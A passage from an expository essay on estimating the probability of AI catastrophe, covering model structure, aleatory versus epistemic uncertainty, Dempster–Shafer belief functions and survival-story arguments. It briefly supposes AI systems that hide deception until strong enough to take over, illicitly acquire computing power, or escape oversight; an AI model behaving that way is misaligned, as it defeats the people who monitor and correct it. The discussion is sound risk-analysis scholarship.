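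His stronger argument for the distribution is practical. Preparing for a medium risk may suit neither a low-risk world nor a high-risk one, so finding out which we are in could be very valuable. This argument doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, but it does require a distribution that represents somebody's actual uncertainty about facts that research could uncover.

### A change to the model's structure

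A distribution over the six probabilities does not show whether six steps in a row is the right model. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that one could just as well treat catastrophe as the default and list the things that must go right to avoid it. Multiplying uncertain probabilities would then lower the chance of survival in most runs, for the same reason that it lowers the chance of catastrophe in Bates's calculation.

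In a follow-up essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Bates tested a different structural assumption. Carlsmith's model doesn't include when events happen, so it can't represent a case in which researchers prevent the catastrophe by solving alignment before a dangerous system can do damage.

Bates changed the model so that the outcome depends on which of three events happens first: an out-of-control AI completes the steps of the earlier model, alignment is solved so thoroughly that the risk falls to zero, or an unrelated catastrophe occurs, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. He ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the dates from his survey but fixing the probability of each step at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure.

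The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The starting figure is close to the ordinary mean in his first essay and much higher than 1.6%. Timing made a difference because respondents disagreed about it. Their median date for solving alignment was 2060, a few years after their median date for catastrophe, so in a model that used only the medians, alignment would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first.

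Not all of the reduction is good news, since in some runs another disaster happened before the AI one. Bates called his version of alignment crude because it arrives all at once and works perfectly, and he did not claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's. He argued that people had spent years refining the probabilities and very little time on the structure. An AI estimate that shows only the spread from one model leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure, which changed the answer by a third in Bates's test.

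### How recent work on AI risk uses distributions

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have since tried to apply the engineers' methods more fully to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. It also finds that published attempts to quantify the risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

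Their colleagues Murray, Quarks and others (2025) applied the approach to a smaller problem than human extinction in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which estimates how much AI adds to the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario, the cost is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of individual steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

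Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and expert review. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, they put this question to human experts. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part.

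For each of the ten factors at each of the five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had 50 such estimates to make in each round. The estimates give a distribution for each expert, which Bates's survey could not provide.

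The simulation also avoids shuffling answers between experts. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of answers. On each pass, the computer chooses one expert at random, draws all the factors from that expert's curves, and multiplies them, so the pessimistic answers of an expert like Bjorn stay together. The simulation may still miss some shared causes, because it links one expert's factors mainly through the ability of the AI system. If an expert is unsure about something else that affects several steps, such as how quickly defenders adapt, independent draws will understate how widely the total could vary.

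The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss. It doesn't include the chance variation in losses from year to year, which would remain even if everyone knew the average.

The spread widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and it was lopsided. In the ransomware scenario, at least three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean. One could say, in Bates's style, that we probably live in a world where losses are lower than the mean. Murray and colleagues based their main comparisons on the mean, which is the figure an insurer would need.

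The other eight scenarios had no panel of human experts. Instead, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its five personas differed less from one another than the nine human experts did. Because the personas all come from one model, a narrow spread among them is weak evidence that the answer is well known.

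The shape of these distributions even changed some of the averages. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated average loss from attacks was lower with the AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimates that the tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its tendency to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. When a few very large losses account for much of an average, trimming them lowers it, whether or not AI helps attackers.

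The human experts' ranges have problems too. If experts judged their own uncertainty well, those furthest from the group should have given the widest ranges. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some were far from their colleagues and still confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. Cyberattacks happen often enough that some of the estimates can be compared with later attacks.

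## The case that there is only one kind of uncertainty

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective school of probability, held that every probability expresses somebody's lack of knowledge. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, describes how he rejected every objective interpretation of probability. He therefore denied that objective chances exist, which anyone who reports a distribution over possible chances seems to accept. On his view, when Analyst A is sure that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.20, that number is A's credence and not a property of AI, and A knows of nothing short of the outcome itself that would change it.

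### Chance as a pattern in beliefs

Schwarz (2025) explains in *De Finetti's Gambit* why a philosopher might want to do without chance. If the chance of heads were the share of tosses that land heads, nobody could toss a fair coin an odd number of times. If chance is a basic physical quantity, it is hard to see how anyone could learn about it, because a coin with a strong bias towards heads can still land tails every time. People do infer a coin's bias from its tosses, but a believer in chance has to assume a rule that connects chances to credences. De Finetti could derive the same inferences without that rule.

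He started from credences about outcomes. Suppose someone with no opinion about chances considers the next three tosses of the trick coin. She gives a credence of 0.26 to three heads, 0.26 to three tails, and 0.08 to each of the six mixed sequences. Her credence in a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. Statisticians call such credences exchangeable.

She can still learn from the tosses. Her credence that the first toss lands heads is 0.5, and her credence that the first two both land heads is 0.26 + 0.08, or 0.34. If the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the second rises to 0.34 / 0.5, or 0.68.

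Her numbers match those of a person who believes that the coin has a fixed bias of either 80% or 20% and gives each a credence of 0.5. For that person, two heads followed by a tail has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.8, which is also 0.08. De Finetti proved that there is always a match of this kind. If a person's credences are exchangeable however long the sequence gets, there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 for which

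P(a given sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ μ(dθ)

Here θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each has a chance θ of landing heads. The distribution μ has the form of a second-order distribution over that chance. So if the order of outcomes does not matter to you, you can update μ by Bayes' theorem as if there were an unknown chance, without believing that one exists.

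Schwarz sketches a proof that shows where θ comes from. The proof treats the tosses as the start of a much longer run. Given the share of heads in the whole run, the first few tosses are like draws without replacement from an urn with that share of white balls. Each draw changes the mix left in a small urn, but in a huge one the change is negligible, so the draws are practically independent. In the limit, θ is just the share of heads in the long run, and μ describes credences about that share.

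*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) applies the theorem to a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success. Researchers began with exchangeable credences about patients and then saw many results, so their μ is now concentrated near 0.6. This explanation doesn't require the drug to have a hidden success rate. When commenters brought up quantum mechanics, Herrmann replied that the theorem doesn't rule out real chances, and that some versions of quantum theory include them. The theorem shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need them.

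Exchangeability is a substantial assumption, though. After sixteen tosses that alternate between heads and tails, most people would have a view about the seventeenth that they wouldn't have after a jumbled sequence with the same totals. Someone with exchangeable credences must treat both sequences alike. Schwarz doubts that an ideally rational person's credences would be exchangeable, and suggests that real people's credences are exchangeable because memory is limited. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences, and nobody could store a credence for each.

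He also thinks de Finetti's strict version gives up too much, since a strict follower can't say that a radioactive atom has a half-life. In Schwarz's milder version, people can make statements about chance, and these can be wrong, but they express a stable pattern of belief about outcomes.

The engineers' best argument for the split can be restated using only credences. In the two-valve example, an engineer who never mentions chance has a credence of 0.0015 that the first valve will fail. A failure would be evidence about valves of this type, raising the engineer's credence that the second will fail to 0.004. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer, 6.0 in a million. A commenter on Herrmann and colleagues' essay warned against omitting this kind of update, using the example of an imagined AI sceptic who multiplies 10%, 1% and 1% to get a risk of 0.001%.

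The theorem is less useful for AI catastrophe, which can happen only once and so provides no sequence of outcomes to reorder. But a follower of de Finetti doesn't need it to make sense of Analyst C. C's two chances become conditional credences: C would give catastrophe a probability of 65% on learning that alignment is hard, and 5% on learning that it is easier. The formula for the epistemic share still works, but its aleatory part now measures the ignorance C would still have after learning how hard alignment is.

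### The dispute over earthquake hazard

If all uncertainty is ignorance, analysts choose where to draw the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. In the 1990s, seismologists had to decide whether this was a problem.

Seismic hazard analysts estimate the yearly probability that ground shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength, and plot the results as a hazard curve. Because they are unsure of the inputs, they get many possible curves. They can average these into a mean curve or report fractiles, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's guidance for such studies required analysts to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout and to show users the full spread of curves that came from the epistemic part.

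A US National Research Council panel objected in 1997 in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of its review of the committee's work. It imagined two models of the same site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as striking at random across the region at a steady average rate. The other contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation, extent and state of stress. Since little is known about those faults, the total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both models, and so is the mean hazard. But the detailed model treats much of the simpler model's chance as ignorance about faults, so the two models give different fractile curves, including different medians.

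Both models are legitimate, so a decision based on the median or any other fractile depends on a choice the panel considered essentially arbitrary. Only the mean is unaffected by that choice. The panel also thought it more natural to describe the uncertainty as ignorance, because people who study earthquake hazard care about rare events in the near future at one place, and those depend largely on the present condition of the rock nearby.

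The committee had conceded much of this in its report, which cited de Finetti for the view that there is conceptually only one kind of uncertainty and called the division "somewhat arbitrary". It defended the separation on practical grounds, such as that it disciplines the analyst and makes communication clearer, and offered de Finetti's theorem as a theoretical foundation. The panel replied that the theorem shows how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty but does not help separate them.

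The panel used a coin toss to illustrate why the label should not affect a decision. Before the toss, all the uncertainty about how the coin will land is aleatory. After it has landed, but before anyone has looked, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. A rational person would accept the same bets at both times. The panel made an exception for decisions that people may have to revisit when the estimated mean changes. Spiegelhalter used a covered coin to show that people have credences about settled facts, and the panel's example shows that they should bet on those facts as they would on chance events.

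The panel did find a detailed analysis of ignorance useful while experts are comparing models and evidence. For the final result, it suggested showing each expert's mean curve, which does not depend on how that expert divides chance from ignorance. A, B and C would again look identical in that format.

When seismologists replace simple procedures for predicting ground motion with more sophisticated ones, variability they had treated as aleatory becomes epistemic, as *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates.

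Reactor engineers have also tried relabelling the inputs of a single model. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) used a model of the pressure at which a cracked weld would rupture. Almost all its inputs were fixed physical quantities, so it was hard to say which should count as random. They ran an outer simulation for the inputs they labelled epistemic and an inner one for those they labelled aleatory, then changed the labels and compared the results a decision-maker might use. From what they called a limited analysis, they concluded that the lessons for decisions would probably not, in general, stay the same when the labels changed. Pooling all the simulated pressures into one distribution avoids this problem, because the pooled distribution does not depend on the labels.

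### What relabelling does to Analyst C

In C's model, alignment difficulty is the only unknown and everything else is chance. Suppose C looks more closely at the hard world and decides that the 65% isn't chance, because catastrophe there depends entirely on hidden facts, such as whether the training method developers will use has a flaw that today's safety tests can't detect. C doesn't know those facts, so the hard world splits into one where catastrophe is certain, with a credence of 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625, and one where it is impossible, with a credence of 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875.

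The same treatment splits the easier world into 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for certain catastrophe and 0.7125 for no catastrophe. C's total credence in certain catastrophe is then 0.1625 + 0.0375 = 0.20. C now has the same position as Analyst B without having changed any opinion about how likely the catastrophe is.

C could also count alignment difficulty among the things that vary by chance, by imagining many civilisations developing AI, with alignment hard for a quarter of them. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.20, and C's analysis is the same as Analyst A's.

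| What C treats as unknown fact | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 20% | 5% | 65% | 42% |
| Alignment difficulty, and the hidden facts in the hard world | 20% | 5% | 100% | 78% |
| Alignment difficulty, and the hidden facts in both worlds | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Every fractile changes between C's original model and the fully traced one. Those below the 75th percentile fall from 5% to 0%, those between the 75th and 80th fall from 65% to 0%, and those above the 80th rise from 65% to 100%. Bates's statement about a risk under 3% concerns a fractile, so it is false in C's original model and true in the fully traced one.

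So a claim that p(doom) is "mostly epistemic" has no definite meaning until the person making it lists which unknowns count as facts. Lohn and Touzet and colleagues all make claims of this kind. If they mean that a sufficiently detailed model would trace the outcome to hidden facts, they may be right, but the same could be said of a roulette wheel or anything else that people treat as random. It also wouldn't be a reason to change anyone's estimate, since the mean is 20% in every row.

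They more plausibly mean that the evidence is thin and that more of it could change an estimate a lot. That is useful to know, but it is a claim about what someone could find out, and the epistemic share measures this only if research could resolve the unknowns in the model.

### Reducible and shared uncertainty

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that the modeller sees a way to reduce. Their position lies between the committee's and de Finetti's. They keep the labels "epistemic" and "aleatory" so that readers can see where more data or a better model might help.

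A modeller's classification of an uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic can change over time. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of the debate in machine learning, adapts Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to a chatbot that has received a vague question. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible, and so aleatory. Once the chatbot finds a follow-up question to ask, it can reduce the uncertainty, which, in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's word, "transforms" into epistemic uncertainty.

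Under this definition, uncertainty about something already settled can be aleatory. Analyst B believes that the outcome is already decided, but if B sees no way to discover it before the systems are in use, B's uncertainty is aleatory. A researcher with access to the systems and a promising test could call the same uncertainty epistemic. Their labels would differ because of what each can find out, not because they disagree about AI.

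Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's more important reason for keeping the labels is that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent, as with the valves and the two safeguards for which C calculated a 10.75% chance of joint failure. But suppose C traces all the remaining chance in the safeguards to hidden facts, so that all of C's uncertainty is epistemic. If the facts are separate for each safeguard, such as an unrelated programming mistake in each, the chance of joint failure is still 10.75%. If one hidden fact decides whether both work, it is 20%. The uncertainty is epistemic in both cases, so C has to know which unknowns the safeguards share to get the right answer.

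Engineers still argue for a firmer distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues (2026) describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person studying it. They warn that blending the two can seriously bias an analysis. In one of their examples, a structure's strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and its load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed and independent, the probability of failure is 0.27%. If the engineer does not know those averages exactly, the failure probability is itself uncertain.

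Now suppose the true average strength in the example is either 45 or 55, and the engineer gives each a credence of 0.5. The failure probability is then about 1.01% or 0.06%, with a mean of 0.54%. That is twice the original figure, so ignoring the doubt about the average would be a serious mistake. An engineer who blends in that doubt, by treating it as extra variation in strength, also gets 0.54%. For a single structure, blending therefore keeps the correct mean but loses the spread between the two probabilities. If several structures share the unknown average and the engineer treats the extra variation as independent for each, blending gives the wrong probability that they fail together.

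### The same dispute in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have had to turn the distinction into formulas for programs that estimate their own uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict one another.

Its clearest example closely resembles Analyst B's case. After training, a program has ruled out all but two possibilities: the chance of a certain outcome is either 0 or 1. Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, so for them it is at its maximum here. Others, including Wimmer and colleagues, hold that it should shrink as possibilities are ruled out, so for them it is close to zero, because only two are left. Even B's epistemic share of 100% therefore depends on a definition. That share follows from the requirements that Sale and colleagues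 set, but a researcher who counts the remaining possibilities would reject it.

Researchers disagree just as much about what "irreducible" means. If a program can fit only straight lines to its data and the true relationship is curved, no amount of data will remove the resulting error. Some researchers therefore call the error aleatoric, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible program could remove it. The same problem arises if Carlsmith's six steps leave out a route to catastrophe. More evidence about each step would not correct the omission, but a different model might.

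Estimates of the two quantities are also hard to tell apart in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues, whose experiments the review describes, tested twelve methods that produce a separate estimate for each kind of uncertainty. The rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, a task meant for the epistemic estimates. This is evidence against the methods more than against the concept, because the methods have to estimate both parts, whereas the variance formula gives an exact division for anyone who has stated their credences, as C has.

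The review suggests that researchers keep the two terms as rough descriptions but say which source of uncertainty they mean and what they want to do about it. It cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly under either label. An AI forecaster who followed this advice would replace "mostly epistemic" with a list of specific unknowns and, for each one, say whether anyone could resolve it in time and which other parts of the estimate depend on it.

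## The case against giving ignorance a probability

De Finetti and the reactor engineers disagreed about whether chance is real, but both expressed ignorance as a probability. Some risk analysts object to this. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability of AI catastrophe merges how likely the catastrophe is with how much evidence anyone has about it. He wants policymakers to ask for two more numbers alongside the probability.

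### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden. One of the visible faces has a star and the other two are blank. Going by the visible faces, 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Two faces definitely lack a star, so up to 4/6 of the faces could have one.

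Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility. The terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If all six faces were visible, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

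For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn writes the result as a triplet, [C, N, I], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

p = C / (C + N)

Ignorance doesn't appear in this formula, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and says 25%. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also says 25%, but has almost no evidence in either direction. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

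Lohn thinks this could explain part of the disagreement between the sceptics who said 0.001 and the concerned participants who said 0.25. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. However, the reasons the two groups gave suggest that they disagreed about the case for catastrophe as well as the case against it.

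However, his formula assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportions as the known part, and the known part is weak evidence for this because it is only 0.4% of the total. An expert could just as reasonably split the unknown part evenly.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
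| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

So the two experts agree on 25% only if both use Lohn's formula. In the bottom row, the expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 100%, as it would even if C were 0.001.

### Can a distribution do the same job?

A Bayesian can reply that a second-order distribution already represents ignorance. Suppose someone assigns a credence of 1/3 to each hidden face of the die having a star, independently of the others. The die then has one, two, three or four stars, with credences of 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. This distribution gives Lohn's Belief as the lowest possible chance of rolling a star (1/6), his Plausibility as the highest (4/6), and his probability as the mean (1/3).

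Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. The credence of 1/3 for each hidden face, for instance, assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face a 1/2 chance of having a star would get a mean of 42%. Someone who started by treating every long-run share of starred faces as equally likely, then updated on the three visible faces, would get 37%. Belief and Plausibility are the same under all three assumptions.

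But a triplet loses information when people do have credences. For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest chances that fit the evidence. Treating the three analysts the same way gives these triplets:

| Analyst | Triplet | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.20, 0.80, 0] | 20% | 20% |
| B | [0, 0, 1] | Undefined | 50% |
| C | [0.05, 0.35, 0.60] | 12.5% | 35% |

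All three analysts say 20%, but readers can recover that figure only from A's triplet. B's triplet leaves out B's view that the methods are four times as likely to work as to fail. Lohn could answer that the triplet should include any evidence B has for that view. B's triplet would then be [0.20, 0.80, 0], the same as A's, and the triplets would no longer show that A's uncertainty is about chance and B's is about facts.

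Ignorance in Lohn's sense therefore differs from the epistemic share. Half of the die's faces are hidden, but with independent credences of 1/3 for the hidden faces, the epistemic share is only about 8%. Seeing those faces would improve a forecast of the next roll only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the roll itself.

### Combining experts who disagree

Dempster–Shafer theory works best when the evidence concerns the reliability of a source. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the remaining 0.2 is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness could still be right. A second witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum.

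If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule discards that case and scales up the rest. The probability that only Mustard's accuser is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The probability is 0.15 that only Plum's is, and 0.05 that neither is. Dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, and leaves 0.125 as ignorance. Yager's rule doesn't rescale, and counts the 0.60 probability that both witnesses are reliable as ignorance too.

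Lohn applies both rules to two experts who say they are 15% and 20% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and how much to trust the experts.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
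| The remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same, and both experts judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Logarithmic pooling is a kind of averaging, so the result lies between the two experts' figures. The other rules treat each expert as a new source of evidence. Belief ranges from 3% to 32% depending on the analyst's choices, even though the experts' statements stay the same. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. Asking the experts for full triplets would settle what they meant by the remainder, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

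Bayesians face a similar choice, but they have to state it. Bayes' theorem gives the 0.042 in the table if both experts started from even odds. An estimate of 15% or 20% is then evidence against catastrophe. If both had started from 10%, the same estimates would be evidence for it, and the combined probability would be 28%.

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, imagined two doctors examining one patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, the other gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. They agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales what is left up to 1, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and counts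 the rest as ignorance.

Multiplying the doctors' probabilities in the usual Bayesian way gives the same result, so Zadeh's example is a weaker objection to Dempster's rule than it looks. The problem arises because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis zero probability. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01.

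The problem could still arise in AI estimates that distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that nothing will go wrong and another is 99% sure of extinction, and both give the remaining 1% to a permanent AI dictatorship. Combining their estimates with Dempster's rule would then yield certainty that the dictatorship will happen.

### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

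Lohn's die at least has a known number of faces. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central limitation of AI risk analysis is that analysts can't list the large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities. Reactor engineers would call this completeness uncertainty. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically.

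The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
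- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is doomed if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins and surviving as soon as one lands heads. Each story's probability of success is therefore conditional on the earlier ones having failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. These figures cover the next few thousand years, and "doom" includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy.

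Cappelen and colleagues conclude that fairly conservative estimates still put the probability of doom at 5% or more. But their 6.25% figure, which comes from assigning 50% to each of four stories, depends on how many stories they list. At 50% each, three stories would give 12.5% and five would give 3.1%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, responds to an earlier version of the paper. He argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no opinion about any of the stories. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so he splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of oversight's 50%. If alignment has failed, only the methods that don't need it are left. Oversight then has a 25% chance of success, and doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

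This calculation is wrong because Grossi removes the oversight methods that need aligned AI from a figure that already excludes them. The original 50% is the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed. His assumptions also contradict one another. He says that alignment, which has a 50% chance, would guarantee the kind of oversight that relies on it, so that kind alone has a 50% chance. If it also makes up only half of all successful oversight, then oversight is certain to succeed and doom is impossible.

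Grossi's warning is still useful to people making such estimates. Someone who chooses 50% while picturing aligned AI systems doing the overseeing has not really imagined alignment failing. Carlsmith warned about this kind of mistake with his six steps.

Grossi's argument about missing possibilities is better. One could add a fifth entry to cover all the survival stories nobody has thought of. Giving that entry a 50% chance lowers the probability of doom to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories and each gets 50%, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing a number or even a range, so any probability of doom is conditional on what the missing entry contains.

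The estimate falls to 0.39% because each new story gets its own 50%, whereas Grossi divided oversight's 50% between its parts. The first way of splitting an entry lowers the probability of doom and the second raises it, and someone with no opinion about the stories has no reason to prefer either. This undermines Grossi's 9.4% but supports his conclusion that ignorance alone can't produce a figure.

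Grossi also points out that pursuing one survival story can damage another. Suppose an accident leads to a ban, research loses its funding, and powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have outdated methods for controlling it. A Bayesian can represent this by lowering the chance of oversight after a failed ban, but only if they think of the possibility.

Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doubts that a catch-all entry helps, since nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't considered. He would use two lists instead. Because both will be incomplete, a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on doom, and a list of ways to be destroyed, such as Carlsmith's, gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070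 would contradict the upper bound of 6.25% for the next few thousand years if both used the same definition of catastrophe.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list may be incomplete, but if the friend stays away, the reason is probably on it. People can judge this about parties because they have seen many friends miss them, but they have no such experience to draw on for AI, since nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

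### Whether evidence can bring estimates together

Even with a complete list, people might never agree on the probabilities. Asteroid impacts have what one could call a canonical probability, meaning that people who start with different estimates end up close together. This happens because telescope surveys and the physics of orbits bear directly on the answer. Some critics of p(doom) argue from Bayes' theorem that an unprecedented catastrophe has no such probability.

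Bayes' theorem multiplies a person's prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than another did. Suppose one theory predicts that AI development will go smoothly until a deceptive system is strong enough to take over, and another predicts that it will go smoothly throughout. Both predict a smooth start, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Two people who initially gave the first theory probabilities of 20% and 2% should therefore keep those probabilities after a smooth start.

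Some evidence could push people's estimates further apart. If a new model finds many security flaws in software, one person may see a dangerous capability and another may see a tool for defenders. Preferring the simpler theory doesn't settle such disagreements, because people who start from different concepts can disagree about which theory is simpler.

The reasoning is valid for evidence that both theories predict equally well, but the theories may disagree about other things that researchers can check. One might imply that training a model not to deceive teaches it to hide its deception, while the other might imply that such training usually works. The experts on steam explosions also had no canonical probability at first, but most of them eventually reached the same conclusion. They agreed on the basic physics, though, whereas people who argue about AI often dispute the mechanism.

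The critics suggest that rival camps should agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring a large amount of computing power, and on what seeing it would mean. If one theory predicts that such events will be common and another that they will be rare, years without one would also be evidence.

### Unreliable numbers and unavoidable choices

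In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that governments must be able to justify restrictions to the people affected. A forecaster can justify a probability with the record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or a history of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

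No past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to estimate its probability from, and no theory lets researchers extrapolate from smaller events, as they can from thousands of small asteroid impacts. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 0.38%.

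Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

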